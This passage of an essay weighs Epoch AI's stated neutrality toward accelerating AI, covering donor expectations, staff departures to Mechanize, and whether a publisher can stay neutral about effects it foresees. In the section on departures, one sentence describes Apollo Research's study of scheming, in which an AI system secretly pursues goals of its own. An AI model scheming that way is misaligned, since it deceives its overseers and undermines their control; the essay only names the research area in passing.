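Michael Dickens, who criticized Epoch on LessWrong, took a position close to the last of these. He thought supporting faster AI would be unjustified even if the total risk of doom were one in a million, unless people not yet born counted for almost nothing. Neel Nanda answered that he cares about the future of humanity but rejects moral views that round present concerns down to zero. Another reader pointed out that AI might prevent other catastrophes, which would lower r and could make it negative. Dickens conceded he hadn't been thinking of that.

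People who want AI sooner also argue from economic growth. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, a forum post, compares pausing AI today to pausing electricity in 1880, and expects AI that can replace human labor to raise growth rates at least tenfold. If growth rose from 3 percent a year to 30, starting a year late would leave output lower by

1 − 1.03 / 1.30 ≈ 21 percent

at every later date for as long as the fast growth lasted. That is an enormous cost for one year. If growth eventually ran into physical limits, however, the late starter would catch up, and the lasting cost would be much smaller. Extinction has no such recovery.

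Better data could narrow the range for r, though Epoch's managers have avoided public work on risk. But data can't determine how much weight F deserves, so two people could accept every figure Epoch has published and still disagree about whether faster AI progress is good.

### What donors thought they were paying for

Dickens wrote that he and others had somehow got the impression that Epoch aimed to reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. He acknowledged that Epoch had explicitly said it didn't, though he had only just learned this. He complained that donors had funded people who went on to build AI. He also felt bad about singling out Epoch and Sevilla, because their unusual openness had exposed them to criticism. He guessed that for every organization as open as Epoch, at least three others were only pretending to care about the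 risk.

His impression was understandable. Open Philanthropy had filed Epoch AI's first large grant under AI risk, and Epoch AI had spoken of studying levers on AI progress, which could suggest that it wanted to influence that progress. But neither the grant's category nor the talk of levers was a promise to slow AI down.

One forum user asked whether Epoch owed refunds to people who had donated before its views shifted. In early 2023, Epoch had been raising money to last until September 2025, so it could still have been spending their donations. The user compared this to a progressive campaign group that becomes moderate and keeps spending progressives' money, but granted that Epoch's shift was smaller and that its donors had arguably received the forecasts they paid for. Someone else asked whether 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, should also refund its donors because it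 had turned its attention to AI.

Epoch's largest donor, Open Philanthropy, seems to have known that it was paying for information. Sevilla told Claybrough that Open Philanthropy funded Epoch mainly for evidence to use in its own models of AI, and that two senior people there had praised the paper on algorithmic progress for providing such evidence. He said Epoch had complete editorial control and had turned down topics that the funder's staff suggested. A donor who wants information has less reason than one who wants a slowdown to complain when the organization declares itself neutral.

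In Manifund's *Investigating and informing the public about the trajectory of AI*, a supporter of Epoch who considers AI misuse and misalignment big issues argues that society changes slowly by default and needs good information to make sensible policy. The supporter is less sure how well Epoch's work reaches decision-makers.

### Forecasters who join the race

In 2025, Epoch co-founder Tamay Besiroglu and several colleagues left to start the automation company Mechanize. Another co-founder, Marius Hobbhahn, had left earlier to start Apollo Research, a safety group that studies scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals of its own.

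Chris Leong called the first departure "a massive burning of the commons". Leong argued that forecasting groups need to hire people with a range of opinions, and that others in the field need to be able to talk freely with those staff. In Leong's view, both become harder if staff then use what they learned "to cash in on the AI boom". Leong wanted forecasting groups to choose staff more carefully, and expected Epoch to have more trouble raising money.

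An Epoch employee replied that this was "a recipe for creating an intellectual bubble". The employee wrote that people will naturally use what they learn for whatever they think is best, and that the safety community would be badly served if all its forecasts came from committed safety advocates. Leong agreed that people should listen to the best forecasters whatever their opinions, but said that deciding whom to fund was a separate matter. That distinction is fair, but forecasters without funding may not produce many forecasts.

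Another commenter asked what the departing staff had misused. A doctor's duty to keep patient records private covers specific information, but a general duty never to use what you learn against the interests of the people who taught you would also bind employees who left OpenAI over safety and then criticized it. Leong answered that the founders were "recklessly accelerating AI". The commenter replied that if this was the real complaint, Leong should have said so at the start and left out the talk of trust.

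The commenter seems mostly right. Hobbhahn presumably took what he had learned at Epoch to Apollo, and Leong's complaint doesn't extend to him. So whether a departure counts as a betrayal depends largely on the sign of w. Leong, posting as casebash, also raised the matter on the Effective Altruism Forum in *casebash's shortform*. Someone who seems to be one of Mechanize's founders replied there that accelerating AI is likely good. Somebody unpersuaded by this defense asked readers not to downvote it, because it deserved to be heard.

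Leong's forecast about money looks wrong so far. Epoch AI (2026) reported raising over ten million dollars in 2025. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given Epoch about $26 million since the neutrality statement, compared with about $22 million in the three years before it. Coefficient might have given more without the statement, but there is no sign that it objected. This probably wouldn't reassure Dickens, who also thought several safety funders had financial conflicts of interest over AI.

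Nanda, who works on safety at Google DeepMind, defended Sevilla's motives. He believed that Sevilla sincerely wanted to reduce existential risk, among other goals, and disagreed with the critics mostly on questions of fact, such as which dangers are most likely. Nanda also thought that a well-informed public generally lowers the risk, but he was less sure that FrontierMath had been a good idea. One reader objected that Sevilla's own statements showed he was doing the work for other reasons. Another compared Epoch to a donor who gives cash to very poor people because empowering them seems good, without a detailed theory of what will follow. That comparison fits Epoch's official position best, and it doesn't depend on Sevilla's private motives.

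### Can a publisher be neutral about effects it foresees?

A research group can reasonably stay neutral about some effects of what it publishes, but not all. A national statistics office publishes unemployment figures knowing they will move the stock market, and nobody expects its staff to ask first whether a rise in share prices would be good. But a laboratory that published the genetic sequence of a lethal virus couldn't excuse itself by saying it was neutral about epidemics.

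Part of the difference is that everyone agrees epidemics are bad, while informed people disagree about whether faster AI progress is. The other part is the size of the possible harm. An unwelcome move in share prices rarely ruins a country, so the statisticians can safely ignore it. Epoch's case resembles the statisticians' in the first respect, but to anyone who gives the future a lot of weight, the size of the possible harm looks more like the laboratory's.

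Epoch's rule about main purposes resembles the doctrine of double effect in moral philosophy. Under this doctrine, a person may do something with a bad side effect if they intend only the good result and don't use the bad effect to get it. The good must also be large enough to justify the bad. Epoch's statement includes a version of the condition about intent but doesn't require the good to justify the bad, so it would allow a study mainly meant to inform the public however much the study sped up AI.

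It is also hard for a project to fail this rule. Even with FrontierMath, Epoch could truthfully say that it accepted OpenAI's commission in order to show the public what AI can do. Outsiders can observe a project's effects more easily than its purpose. Epoch also says it works on projects that slow AI as well as projects that advance it, but it gives no example of a project that slows AI.

Sevilla announced Epoch's neutrality openly, so it isn't dishonest, and an organization whose staff can't agree on how much weight to give acceleration needs some way to make decisions. But staying neutral on whether acceleration is good still means deciding how to treat it. Someone who thinks each day of delay matters will reasonably see a weight of zero as taking the other side, and a keen accelerationist could make the same complaint if Epoch shelved a useful paper.

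### Would anyone trust a group that wanted AI slowed?

The usual argument for neutrality is that people wouldn't trust figures from a campaigning group. A group committed to slowing AI would be tempted to publish alarming trends quickly and hold back anything that might help a lab, so readers who knew about the commitment would discount even its honest findings.

History suggests that a research group can overcome this problem. Scientists from the wartime atomic bomb project founded the Federation of American Scientists in 1945 because they wanted nuclear weapons under control. Journalists and researchers around the world now rely on its estimates of how many warheads each country has. Its sources and methods are public, so a skeptic can check a count without sharing the federation's politics. Skeptics could check most of Epoch's databases in the same way, but not FrontierMath, because its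 problems are private.

A group that campaigned against fast progress might also lose access to the labs. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI as clients for benchmarks or model evaluations, and also lists a small pilot for Anthropic. But the managers' fear of alienating skeptics by talking about risk looks more dated now. Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026) reports that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the American government in July 2026 for tools to slow AI if needed. Deccan Chronicle's *Is It Possible To Slow Down Development of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown. A lab whose chief executive holds this view would find it hard to justify refusing to work with a research group that shares it.

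People who want a slowdown may be better off if Epoch stays neutral. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal for the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown", stretching the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade. Verification needs figures that both governments accept. Chinese officials would have little reason to accept them from an American group that had campaigned for the deal, though they might not trust any American nonprofit. Safety-minded people also still use Epoch's data. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), an episode about why experts disagree over when human-level AI will arrive, lists four items of Epoch data among its sources.

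These are good reasons for Epoch to report its findings without favoring a side, but weaker reasons for it to ignore the speed of AI progress when choosing what to study or publish. A group could promise never to slant its results and still decline projects that it expects to help developers much more than the public, as long as it said so. Staff who disagree about whether faster AI progress is good might still agree on a rule, such as asking outsiders for advice before publishing anything likely to save a leading lab more than a month, which the 2022 procedure allowed them to do.
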